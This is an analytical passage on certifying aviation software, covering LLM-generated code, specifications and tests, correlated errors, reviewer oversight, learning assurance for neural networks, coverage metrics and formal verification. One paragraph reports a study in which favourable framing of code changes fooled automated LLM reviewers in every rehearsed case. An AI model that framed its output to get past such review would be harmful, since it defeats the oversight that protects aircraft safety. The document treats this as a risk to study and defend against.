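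Formal proof doesn't remove this problem, because a proof only connects the code to a specification. In *AutoFraming*, Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026) work with models that write formal specifications for finished C code. A tool called Frama-C then tries to prove that the code meets them. One of their examples is a function that adds two stored numbers and writes the sum to a location the caller chooses. It copies the first number to that location and then adds the second. With 3 and 5, the answer should be 8. But if the caller chooses the location where the 5 is stored, the first step overwrites the 5 with a 3, and the answer is 6.

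An earlier system called Preguss had generated a specification for this function, and Frama-C proved it in full even though it omitted the requirement that the two memory areas be separate. On 84 functions from real programs, including a small operating system and a parser for security certificates, Preguss's specifications passed 94% of their proof steps. Only the specifications for 28 of the functions passed the checks on how they described the memory a function changes and the data those changes depend on.

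Zhou and colleagues raised this to 78 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 77 with GPT-5.2, both since overtaken by newer models. Most of the gain came from conventional program analysis, which worked out the memory conditions and wrote them into the specification before the model wrote the rest. When they left out that analysis and relied on the model to repair its specifications from Frama-C's error messages, the figure was 53. The method describes what the code does far more completely, but a specification derived from line 7 would be just as provable as any other, so whether the code should do what it does still has to be checked against the requirements.

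It is better to generate assertions from the written requirement, as in the ESBMC experiment in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*. But the two models in that experiment, both now outdated, were also given the C code, so an assertion could follow the code where the code differed from the requirement. Withholding the code would be safer, though matching the assertion to the program's variables would take more work.

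An assessor can sometimes tell from the version history whether the requirements or the code came first. The order is clear if reviewers approved the requirements in March and the code was added in May, but not if the requirements, code, tests and trace links were all added on the same afternoon.

### One misreading in every document

Suppose a developer gives HLR-1 to a single model and asks for everything below it, before any reviewer has asked whether "weight on the wheels" means weight on one main leg or both. The model assumes that weight on either leg is enough.

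- **Low-level requirement:** set *weight* to true when the switch on either main-gear strut reads "compressed".
- **Code:** `weight = left_strut || right_strut;`
- **Commentary on the link:** either leg is sufficient, so that the spoilers extend promptly when a crosswind landing puts one leg down first.

The model then writes three tests, with the wheels still and the throttles at idle.

| Left strut | Right strut | Expected by the test | Result | What the safety engineers wanted |
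|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed | Free | Extend | Extend, pass | Retract |
| Free | Compressed | Extend | Extend, pass | Retract |
| Free | Free | Retract | Retract, pass | Retract |

The three tests give full MC/DC for the line, and every item is linked in both directions. But the safety engineers had wanted the code to require compression on both legs, so that one faulty switch could not raise the spoilers in the air. Airliners routinely descend with their throttles at idle. With this code, a strut switch that sticks at "compressed" during such a descent will extend the spoilers half a second later.

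Separate readers might have exposed the ambiguity by disagreeing. If a tester had taken "weight on the wheels" to mean both legs, the first test would have expected "retract" and failed, and the tester and programmer would have gone back to HLR-1 to settle who was right. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader gets such a phrase wrong one time in ten. Two readers who err independently will both get it wrong one time in 100. If the same model writes the code and the tests, the figure stays close to one in ten, and the tests add almost no protection against such errors. Human readers aren't fully independent either, since they read the same sentence and may have had the same training, so the real difference is smaller.

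Where DO-178C requires independence, the person who wrote a piece of code may not also write the tests of its low-level requirements. The rule covers only people, so under a literal reading, two engineers comply if one prompts a model for the code and the other prompts the same model for the tests. The stricter nuclear rule, which requires separate organisations, has the same gap if both organisations use the same model.

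Zinovyeva and colleagues list "correlated blind spots" among the main dangers of their assistant. They keep the checker separate from the generator and let developers, rather than the model, decide when to run it. They say test generation would need the same separation. For the spoilers, the simplest way to do this would be to have a tester work from HLR-1 and SYS-2 without having seen the model's low-level requirements.

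Some generated tests can't fail. Peter Seres, of the tool company Astra Labs, gives an example in *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs* (2025). The test passes a number to a temperature converter and compares the result with an expected value, which it gets by calling the same converter. A coverage tool will count the code as covered because the test runs it, but the test doesn't check the code against a requirement. A reviewer who reads the test closely will spot this at once.

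### Reviewers and fluent text

In the spoiler example, a human reviewer still has to compare the low-level requirement with HLR-1. The commentary about crosswinds makes that harder because it is correct, though it leaves out the faulty switch. Extending the spoilers on a signal from either leg would have helped Lufthansa flight 2904 at Warsaw, so a reviewer who knows that accident may find the argument especially convincing.

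In *Culture Clashes*, a paper from the April congress of the engineering body SAE, Thomas and Wagner (2026) classify uses of language models in safety engineering by how autonomous the model is, how much its output matters and how observable that output is. By these criteria, a model that suggests an extra test to an engineer poses a modest risk, while one that produces a whole chain from requirement to test poses a much larger one. They warn against both over-reliance and unwarranted rejection. They analyse possible uses but do not measure how often reviewers make mistakes.

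The AUMOVIO study offers a little evidence on how far developers trust generated code. Nine of the company's developers used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. One said its code always followed the rules, five said it did most of the time, two said sometimes and one said never, so they evidently didn't take the good automated scores at face value. Zinovyeva and colleagues also stress that developers used the checking tool most, but it got four votes and the other two tools got three each. The developers were volunteers reporting on themselves, and nobody recorded how much generated code they accepted or what they changed before accepting it, so the pilot can't show whether they missed errors.

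Handing the review to another model may not help. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite a 2026 security study by Mitropoulos and colleagues, who found that the way a code change was described swayed automated reviewers. An attacker who could rehearse against a copy of the review system got through in every case tested. The spoiler commentary frames the change favourably in much the same way, though it isn't an attack.

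NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in the agency's software handbook, advises projects to measure how well human oversight works, for example by tracking how often people override the AI and how long they spend on each task. A reviewer who approves 200 generated functions in a day without rejecting any probably isn't reading them, although it's possible that all 200 were correct. A more direct check would be to plant known mistakes, such as the either-leg requirement, and count how many the reviewers find.

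### What the vendors say

Tool vendors mostly accept that people must check a model's output, and argue that their products make the checking affordable. Seres says that qualifying a language model under DO-330 is not currently feasible, so developers should mark every AI-generated item and track whether someone has reviewed it. He adds that continuous checking by AI offsets the cost of the extra reviews, but gives no figures. Marking the items is good practice even if there is no saving, because it lets an assessor see whether the same model wrote a requirement and its test.

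*AI-Generated Code Risks*, published by the requirements-management software vendor Jama Software, sets a different limit, claiming that a model can write the code but not the safety case. A model can produce a document that looks like a safety case, so the claim holds only if "write" includes knowing that the argument is true. Parasoft, which sells testing tools, recommends combining tightly constrained models with traceable evidence and rigorous review.

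### What the agencies have said

Aviation agencies have said much more about AI that runs on board aircraft than about AI that helps write conventional code. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) is an interim policy for the agency's own work. It requires FAA employees to review generated content for accuracy and completeness before publishing it, but sets no conditions for aircraft makers that use AI to generate flight code.

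The closest thing applicants have to a position from the FAA is a set of principles presented with its AI roadmap (FAA, 2024). The agency regards AI as an engineering tool, wants to use as much existing regulation as possible, and expects applicants to demonstrate compliance. For generated code, these principles imply that DO-178C still applies. The roadmap also suggests that AI could generate the documents that support certification. Graydon and Lehman (2025), of NASA's Langley centre, quote that passage in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* as an example of the "buzz" that led them to ask whether any science supported such uses.

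NASA is more cautious. Its handbook recommends limiting AI to applications that are not safety-critical unless the appropriate authority has approved a documented safety case and risk controls. This recommendation covers language models and agents, but it is less clear whether it covers a model that only drafts ordinary code for people to verify. For such code, the handbook also refers to NASA's existing rule on auto-generated source code. Under an older edition of NASA's guidance on that rule, projects should verify the generating tool and control its version and inputs, which for a language model would include the prompts.

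NASA's Aviary is an aircraft design tool rather than flight software. Its developers allow AI-written contributions if the contributor discloses them. They recommend small, targeted uses because, in their experience, heavy use produces large, fragmented code that is hard to maintain. They say they may revise this advice as models improve.

EASA's work for 2024 to 2027 covers "trustworthy AI tools" separately from the rules for AI on board, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA will extend its proposed rules to generative AI later. Outside aviation, ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026) notes that a draft international standard, ISO 22440, has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

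For now, EASA's September statement is the most useful one for a developer who wants to generate flight code, because under it, the need for qualification depends on whether the output is "fully and independently verified". The statement does not specify whether a check by a second copy of the same model would count as independent.

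## Certifying a component that was trained, not written

When a language model writes flight software, people can still read the code before it flies, but if the aircraft carries a neural network, they can read only the program that runs the network. They can learn almost nothing from that program about how the network will behave.

### Where the chain breaks

Most of the program repeats one calculation, which in C might look like this:

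```c
for (i = 0; i < n_out; i++) {
    sum = bias[i];
    for (j = 0; j < n_in; j++) sum += weight[i][j] * input[j];
    output[i] = sum > 0 ? sum : 0;
}
```

A low-level requirement for it is easy to write: for each output, multiply every input by its weight, add up the products and a fixed number called the bias, and replace a negative result with zero. Every line of the code traces to that requirement. But the same code could be used in a network that reads handwriting. The numbers stored in `weight` and `bias` are what make a network find aircraft. Suppose the entry in row 12, column 407 is −0.0183. No requirement gives a reason for that value, and nobody could say what would go wrong if it were −0.0193. In the spoiler function, by contrast, a reviewer who saw 720 could tell it was wrong, because LLR-2 gave the threshold as 72.

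A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE, set up in 2019, described this problem in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, a "statement of concerns" that examines why developers cannot rely on the existing standards. In *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), its slides for a meeting with the FAA, the committee wrote that the low-level design the machine develops "is not directly traceable to functional needs".

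In slides from 2023, Darren Cofer, an engineer at the avionics company Collins Aerospace, calls the traceability objectives "irrelevant" to machine learning. Cofer argues that neither the weights nor the lines of code represent design choices that anyone could trace to specific requirements. This is slightly too strong for the code, which can be traced to a requirement, but only one about the arithmetic it must perform.

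Structural coverage gives no warning either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a network, because every input exercises all of it to some degree.

### The W-shaped process

EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops machine-learned avionics, worked out a replacement for the missing links in two joint projects. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and back up through testing. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a W-shaped process. In the first V, developers set requirements for the learned component, collect data, train a model and verify it. In the second, they convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and verify it again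 there. EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for the planned steps that give confidence in the trained model.

Cima and colleagues use the example of a system that detects other aircraft in camera images. The table shows what its traceability chain might contain and one sensible way to divide the reviewing.

| Link | What the developer records | Who could review it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
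| System requirement | How early to warn the pilot, and how many misses and false alarms are tolerable | Safety engineers, pilots | The warning comes too late for the pilot to turn |
| Operational design domain | The light, weather, backgrounds and kinds of aircraft the system must handle | System engineers, pilots | Nobody lists a condition that occurs in service |
| Data requirements | How many images each condition needs, and how accurate the labels must be | Safety engineers | Rare conditions get too few images |
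| Data sets | The origin, label and processing of each image | Someone who neither collected nor labelled the images | Labels are wrong, or test images resemble training images |
| Training | The network's structure, settings, software versions and final weights | A second machine-learning engineer | Nobody can reproduce the model |
| Verified model | Scores on the test data, and every known failure | Independent testers, safety engineers | The average score hides a weakness in one condition |
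| Target computer | An exact description of the model, the code, and any differences in output | Software engineers working to DO-178C | Rounding changes the results |

### From the warning time to the images

The first links work much as they do for ordinary software. Suppose the system must warn the pilot 25 seconds before a possible collision. Two light aircraft closing at 250 knots cover about 3.2 km in that time. At that distance, an aircraft with a ten-metre wingspan would be about 12 pixels wide in a camera that spreads 4,000 pixels across 60 degrees. Engineers can therefore derive, review and trace the requirement "Detect an aircraft 12 pixels wide".

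The next step down would be a rule for telling an aircraft from a bird when either occupies only 12 pixels. Nobody knows how to write one that works well enough, so the developer uses a neural network. Instead of writing the rule, the developer must specify which examples are needed and collect them.

That depends on the operational design domain, the conditions under which the component is meant to work. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) note in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* that EASA makes defining this domain central but gives developers no further guidance on how to do it. They propose a standard table for defining it.

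Suppose the domain has five kinds of light, four backgrounds, five kinds of aircraft, four seasons and three ranges of distance, which makes 1,200 combinations. To be 95% confident that the system misses fewer than one aircraft in 100 in each combination, a tester would need about 300 encounters per combination without a miss, or 360,000 in total. Developers would have to merge some combinations, and a reviewer can ask whether, for example, gliders over snow belong with gliders over cloud.

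This table partly serves as a trace matrix, because a combination with no images shows up as an empty cell. But if nobody thought of wildfire smoke, the table will have no cell for it, just as the spoiler analysis left out the bounced landing.

Collecting the images is a large job. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said the company divides the world into regions and flies an aeroplane and a helicopter over Europe and the United States to gather data on terrain ranging from deserts to mountains (Scerri, 2025, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era*).

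### Training and testing the model

Developers split the data three ways. They use the training set to adjust the weights and the validation set to choose between candidate models, and they keep the test set for the final evaluation.

The split between training and test data is easy to get wrong. Neighbouring frames of a flight video are almost identical, so if one goes into the training set and the next into the test set, the network is tested on an image almost the same as one it trained on. Assigning whole flights to one set or the other avoids this. Cima and colleagues also warn that evaluating several models on the test set can invalidate the guarantees drawn from it. If a developer tests 20 equally good models and keeps the one with the best score, that score will be partly due to luck.

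Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA requires developers to qualify training software only if they claim credit for it, as with a compiler, and that it prefers developers to rely on the software as little as possible and concentrate on the finished model.

One of EASA's harder demands is a numerical bound on generalisation, meaning how far performance may drop on images the network has never seen. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theoretical analysis, and EASA has run a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods.

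The last step of learning assurance is an independent check that the data met its requirements and that the developers used it correctly throughout. The FAA has tried the whole process in a research project with Daedalean on a network that guides aircraft to a runway. AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* reports that in flight tests the network identified runways both in and outside its training data. This is encouraging evidence that the network generalises, but the project was meant to inform certification policy and did not approve a product.

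### Moving the model to the aircraft

Developers train networks on powerful machines with software that would be unsuitable for an aircraft, so they have to convert the trained network. The converted copy gives slightly different answers because it adds numbers in a different order, which affects how the computer rounds them. With three significant figures, for example, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

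*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025), a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, proposes a way to show that such differences don't matter. It uses "semantics preservation" to mean that the copy on the target computer still passes every check that the trained model passed.

Their method starts with an exact description of the trained model, including its operations, weights and how they fit together. Programmers use this description as their low-level requirements. They can trace code to a requirement such as "The weight in row 12, column 407 shall be −0.0183", and a reviewer can check it, but this proves only that the number was copied correctly.

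The copy's error can't exceed the trained model's error plus the difference between the two models' outputs. So if the detector may misplace an aircraft by at most 10 pixels, and the trained model was never more than 7 pixels out, the copy is acceptable as long as it stays within 3 pixels of the trained model. Engineers can therefore check the copy using only the trained model's answers, without knowing where the aircraft really was. Valot and colleagues work out similar margins for averages, classification scores and detection scores.

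They tried this on two small networks for helicopters, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates the loads on it. For the weight estimator, the strictest check required a score of at least 0.83 on a measure of fit. The trained model scored 0.841, which left a margin of 0.008 for differences in output. On a processor designed for embedded systems, the largest difference over 4,288 samples was 0.0000007. Storing numbers less precisely usually saves memory and time, but it made the differences larger. A 14-bit version passed with a largest difference of 0.002, and a 12-bit version failed with 0.02.

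Valot and colleagues checked the margin on samples and left a proof for all inputs to later work. The open-source code generators they considered couldn't handle the weight estimator, so the team rebuilt it by hand in SCADE. Neither network works on images, where the margins can be tight. Detection in images is often scored by dividing the area where the network's box and the true box overlap by the total area the two cover, and a common pass mark is somewhere above 50%. For a distant aircraft 12 pixels wide and 4 high, moving the box one pixel sideways and one pixel down cuts the score from 100% to 52%.

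Even a perfect copy of the trained model has the same errors as the original. It is also valid only for the computer on which it was verified. If the hardware or supporting software changes, EASA's guidance calls for an impact analysis to decide which objectives to reassess.

### ED-324/ARP6983

The joint committee has been turning these ideas into a standard, which EUROCAE will publish as ED-324 and SAE as ARP6983. It is meant to sit between the existing standards for aircraft systems and those for software and hardware, without changing either.

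The draft's basic unit of assurance is the machine-learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the data processing they need. Its requirements trace to the system in the usual way. Below that level, the draft replaces low-level requirements with objectives for data, model design, training and verification. DO-178C applies again when programmers implement the model.

The August 2025 version covered only supervised learning, in which every training example comes with the correct answer, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. Developers still had to do a functional hazard assessment, and they could use the standard only if the result was Level C or lower. Bezzecchi and colleagues say there was no agreement even on initial guidance for Levels A and B. The draft also left out information security and human factors.

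Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments, which the committee was still working through that August. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited more comments until mid-September. The committee then planned a second ballot for March 2026 and publication in June. EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists the document as a draft targeted for 31 December 2026, and neither body appears to have published it by early October. Supporting information, use cases and a study of reinforcement learning are due in mid-2027.

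The two main regulators want different things from the draft standard. EASA's main concern was whether it would be ready in time for EASA's own rules. The FAA objected that the draft concentrates on how developers make a model and gives too little guidance on evaluating the model itself. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the deployed model and then show that the model meets them. These properties include the model's expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and how completely the data covers the valid inputs.

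### EASA's guidance and proposed rules

EASA sorts AI systems by how they share work with people, separately from the design assurance levels. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under a person's oversight, and Level 3 systems may run with little or no human involvement. A traffic detector that only alerts the pilot would be Level 1, even if its software has to meet design assurance Level C.

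The agency now has three documents at different stages:

| Document | Date | Covers | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning at AI Levels 1 and 2 | Usable guidance, but not definitive |
| NPA 2025-07 | November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI | Comments closed in March; responses awaited |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 | Comments closed on 12 August |

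EASA says applicants can use Issue 2 to prepare for approval until formal rules exist, and that its staff may refer to it in individual certification projects. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Issue 2, like the draft standard, excludes design assurance Levels A and B for now.

NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, responds to the European Union's AI Act and is the first step towards binding rules. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the notice proposes general standards on AI assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. A second proposal will apply these standards to particular areas of aviation.

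Proposed Issue 3 goes well beyond the draft standard. EASA (2026) says the Level 3 systems it explores could allow operations where the human user is remote or absent. Reinforcement learning also weakens the data chain. The model learns by trying actions, usually in a simulator, and receiving rewards, so its own behaviour determines much of its training data. There may be no fixed set of labelled images to review, so reviewers would have to judge the simulator and the rewards instead.

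### Whether a regulator has approved one

No regulator appears to have approved a safety-critical machine-learned function for civil aircraft yet. The closest candidate has been PilotEye, a traffic detector that Daedalean developed with the American company Avidyne. It uses cameras to look for aircraft and other hazards, including gliders that transmit no position signal, and alerts the pilot. Its weights are fixed after training.

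Avidyne applied for approval in December 2021, with the FAA leading the work and EASA validating it at the same time, according to Future Transport News' *Artificial Intelligence for Flight Control and Situational Awareness*. The expected certification date has since slipped. Warwick's *Machine Learning Advances Toward Certification For Cockpit Use* reported that Daedalean expected certification by the end of 2024 or early 2025. In June 2025, AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* put the date at the end of that year and reported that two of the four audits were complete. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye* reported the same progress that autumn and said no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation.

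Destinus, a maker of unmanned aircraft, has since bought Daedalean. Aerospace Testing International reports that civil work will continue alongside new defence projects. In September 2026, *AI Comes to the Cockpit* (Siff, 2026) still included PilotEye among the AI products on their way to general aviation. Neither regulator appears to have announced an approval.

Collins has got further in agreeing how to certify a simpler function, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. The FAA approved an issue paper, a project-specific agreement on how Collins could show compliance. This shows that the FAA and an applicant can agree on the evidence, which is useful, but it does not mean that the FAA has approved the network. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, draw the broader conclusion that existing processes can certify machine learning.

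The function is also Level D, so Collins did not have to trace low-level requirements to code, the link that neural networks break. PilotEye is Level C, where DO-178C requires that link, so its approval would be a much more informative precedent.

### What data traceability preserves

Supporters of data traceability argue that it serves the purpose of the old rule. An auditor can follow the chain from the 25-second warning to the 12-pixel requirement, then to the data requirements, the images and the training run, and somebody has reviewed each step. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that these records help engineers find the root causes of anomalies and prove which data and settings produced the delivered model.

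The opposing view is that all this records how a model was made but not why it behaves as it does. The FAA's criticism of the draft standard is consistent with this view. So is a comment by a Collins speaker, quoted in Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, that the company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, whatever the underlying technology.

Suppose PilotEye, or a similar system, fails to notice a glider. An investigator traces the records and finds that the training set had plenty of gliders, but none over snow. Without the records, nobody would have this valuable lead, but it is still a guess about the cause. To test it, the developer adds images of gliders over snow and retrains the network. The new network finds the glider, but it may now miss helicopters that the old one detected, so the developer has to repeat all the verification. By contrast, an engineer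 could see the mistyped 720 in the spoiler code, correct it and show that no other line had changed.

Data traceability is weakest at detecting orphans. In the trace table for the spoilers, line 7 stood out because of its empty cell. If a network has learned to ignore anything near a smudge on the lens, no single line corresponds to that behaviour. It is spread across thousands of weights, which all trace to the same approved training run.

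Data traceability keeps the rule's requirement that people decide what a component must handle and let others check those decisions, but it does not ensure that the component does nothing else. For that assurance, a developer has to rely on tests and proofs about the finished network, or on a design in which something simpler can override it. The limit at Level C is reasonable while that evidence is immature, and the FAA is right to ask for more of it at Level C too.

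## Testing and proving properties of neural networks

Testers of a finished network want a measure that shows what their tests have missed, as structural coverage does for code.

Measuring coverage of the program that runs the network does not help, because a single image runs every line whether or not the weights are right. The image even achieves MC/DC, because the only decision apart from the loop counters is whether a sum is positive, and the thousands of sums will include both outcomes. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks, including image classifiers, steering networks for cars and malware detectors. Ten random inputs ran all the code for every network, and one input was enough for most of them.

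### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed counting the network's units, or neurons, instead of its lines. A neuron counts as covered if its output rises above a chosen threshold *t* in at least one test:

```
neuron coverage = neurons with output > t in at least one test
                  --------------------------------------------
                              all neurons
```

With the threshold at 0.75, the ten inputs that ran every line of code covered at most 33% of the neurons in any network, and only 0.3% in one large image classifier. So neuron coverage at least distinguishes a small set of tests from a thorough one.

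The argument for neuron coverage is that different neurons tend to respond to different features. Pei and colleagues imagine a network that sorts pictures into faces and cars, with one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. If the network mistakes a clown for a car, ordinary tests will probably never reveal the error, because few pictures contain a red nose. Neuron coverage would not reveal it either, because an ordinary face activates the first neuron and a red car activates the second, so both count as covered before anyone has tested a clown.

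The share of neurons that a test set covers also depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.75, a full test set of 10,000 images covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in three networks that read handwritten digits. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) reports that a few training images can cover every neuron when the threshold is zero. A certification standard would have to set a threshold, and no safety requirement gives a reason for choosing a particular value.

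DeepXplore also finds errors. It takes several networks trained for the same job and alters an input until they disagree, while pursuing a coverage goal of activating neurons that earlier tests left inactive. It found thousands of disagreements. In one, a steering network correctly turned left on the original image but turned right, into a guardrail, when the image was slightly darker. The tool is useful, but the coverage goal may not be the reason. In three trials on the digit networks, the tool found fewer disagreements with the goal switched on than without it (776 against 871 in the first). Pei and colleagues reply that the inputs found with the goal were more varied, and that many disagreements may share one cause.

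### MC/DC between neurons

Sun and colleagues adapted MC/DC by treating each neuron as a decision and the neurons in the layer before it as its conditions. A neuron's sign is positive if its sum is zero or more, and negative otherwise. Their main measure, sign-sign coverage, looks at each pair of neurons in adjacent layers and asks for two tests between which:

- the earlier neuron changes sign
- every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign
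- the later neuron changes sign.

Three further versions replace one or both of the sign changes with a sufficiently large change in value.

The paper's first worked example shows how much this differs from MC/DC for code. In it, three neurons feed a fourth, and a neuron with a negative sum passes on zero.

| Neuron | First test | Second test | Weight towards the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition under test | 0.4 | −1, passed on as 0 | 2 |
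| Second neuron | 0 | 2 | −7 |
| Third neuron | −0.1, passed on as 0 | −1, passed on as 0 | 1 |
| Decision | 0.8 | −14 | |

Of the three earlier neurons, only the first changes sign, and the decision changes sign too, so the pair counts as covered. But the first neuron did not cause the decision's sign to change. Switching it off would have lowered the decision from 0.8 to 0, which still counts as positive. The fall to −14 came from the second neuron, which rose from 0 to 2 but kept its sign. In the spoiler code, the other conditions stay fixed when *idle* changes, so the test shows that *idle* matters, whereas covering a pair of neurons may not show that the earlier neuron changed the decision's sign.

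Sun and colleagues generated tests for ten small digit-reading networks, each at least 97% accurate. The tests achieved between 87% and 100% sign-sign coverage. Between 6% and 19% of the test pairs were adversarial examples, meaning two nearly identical images that the network labels differently. Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that the coverage measure helps testers find faults.

### Whether coverage finds the faults

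Li, Ma and colleagues (2019) conclude in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* that the faults credited to high coverage more likely came from the search for adversarial examples. In their preliminary experiments, adversarial examples appeared throughout the finely divided space that coverage measures define, while natural images were sparse. Sun and colleagues' method is open to this objection. Among the inputs that would satisfy a coverage condition, their program looks for the one closest to the original image, which is also a good way to find adversarial examples.

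Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took two standard methods of producing adversarial examples and added a term that rewards activating more neurons. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they generated 2,095 test sets, with over 200,000 images in total, for eight networks. They then checked whether test sets with higher neuron coverage were better in three respects.

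| Quality of the tests | Results with a strong positive link to coverage | Results with a negative link |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| Looking like natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Producing a balanced range of outputs | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Raising coverage therefore tended to make the tests worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as a target, but they do not call it useless. Gay and colleagues found much the same for MC/DC on avionics code, where tests generated to reach the target did worse than random ones.

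Defenders of MC/DC usually argue that certification uses it only to check existing tests. This argument is much weaker for neuron coverage. If neuron 212 of an aircraft detector stays below the threshold in every test, it may respond to gliders over snow, or to nothing that ever occurs in flight. No requirement mentions the neuron, so an engineer can't look up what it should respond to, and can't remove it as dead code without testing the whole network again.

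*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) nevertheless described these measures as likely candidates for certification procedures. Later measures were designed to fix their weaknesses, with mixed results. The best known, NLC, uses no thresholds and measures how widely neurons' outputs vary, individually and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, show that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with values 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

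Adding a test can lower the NLC score, so NLC ignores any test that does. The score then depends on the order of the tests, and Kim and colleagues found differences of up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so it can't show when testing is complete. Kim and colleagues describe a more promising idea, Input Domain Coverage, which measures the inputs rather than the network's neurons. It uses a second network to reduce each input to a few features, then counts which combinations of features the tests include. Its scores correlate strongly with finding faults. The question is then, once again, whether the tests cover the operational design domain.

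### Proofs about ACAS Xu

Coverage is a substitute for testing every input, but for small networks a proof can sometimes deal with every input in a region. The standard example is an experimental version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original design looks up its advice in a very large table. Researchers trained 45 small networks to reproduce the table in much less memory. Each network handles a different combination of the previous advice and the time left before the two aircraft reach the same height.

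Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and weak or strong turns to the left or right. The network has 300 hidden neurons, each of which passes on either its sum or zero. The neurons can therefore be switched on and off in up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros.

Once the pattern is fixed, the network is an ordinary set of linear equations, and a computer can easily check whether any input in the region leads to bad advice. Checking 2³⁰⁰ patterns in turn is out of the question. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, found a way to avoid most of them. To prove a property, their program looks for an input that breaks it:

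1. Write down the conditions on the inputs, the network's equations and the bad output.
2. Solve them while ignoring the rule that turns negative sums into zeros.
3. If some neurons break that rule in the solution, adjust their values and try again.
4. If a neuron keeps breaking it, split the problem into one case with the neuron on and another with it off.

If every case is impossible, the property holds throughout the region. Otherwise the program returns an input for which the network gives the wrong advice.

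Reluplex proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching. When the aircraft are far apart in height and the previous advice was a weak left turn, one network was supposed to advise either the same turn or "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it advised neither. The program ran out of time on a few questions.

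The proofs are much stronger evidence than any coverage figure, and the failed property shows that the method finds real mistakes. But the proofs cover only the properties somebody thought to write down. They also assume exact arithmetic, so a developer would still have to account for rounding on the aircraft's computer.

### Larger networks and images

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) says that formal verification becomes impractical above a few thousand neurons. The problem is NP-complete, so in practice the work can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. That limit is reasonable for exact methods like Reluplex, but too low for narrower questions.

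Newer verifiers avoid most of this work by calculating bounds. Suppose a neuron computes 4 − 2*a*, and *a* lies between 0 and 1 everywhere in the region. The sum then lies between 2 and 4, so the neuron is always on, and the verifier can rule out half of the remaining patterns. If the sum could be negative or positive, the verifier can use a slightly too wide range for the neuron's output, and consider the on and off cases separately only if the proof fails. Using the wider range can't lead the verifier to prove a false property, though it may prevent it from proving a true one.

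With such methods, tools like α,β-CROWN have verified properties of image classifiers with millions of weights. VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers, has included a network with about 138 million. These figures are not comparable with the 300 neurons of ACAS Xu, because the properties checked for image networks are much narrower. The usual one is that no slight alteration to one particular picture can change the answer, whereas the ACAS Xu proofs covered whole ranges of distance, angle and speed.

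People ask that question partly because they can state it precisely. "The other aircraft is less than a kilometre away" is a simple condition on one of ACAS Xu's inputs. But nobody knows how to write "the picture contains a glider" as a condition on pixels, which is largely why a network is needed for that task.

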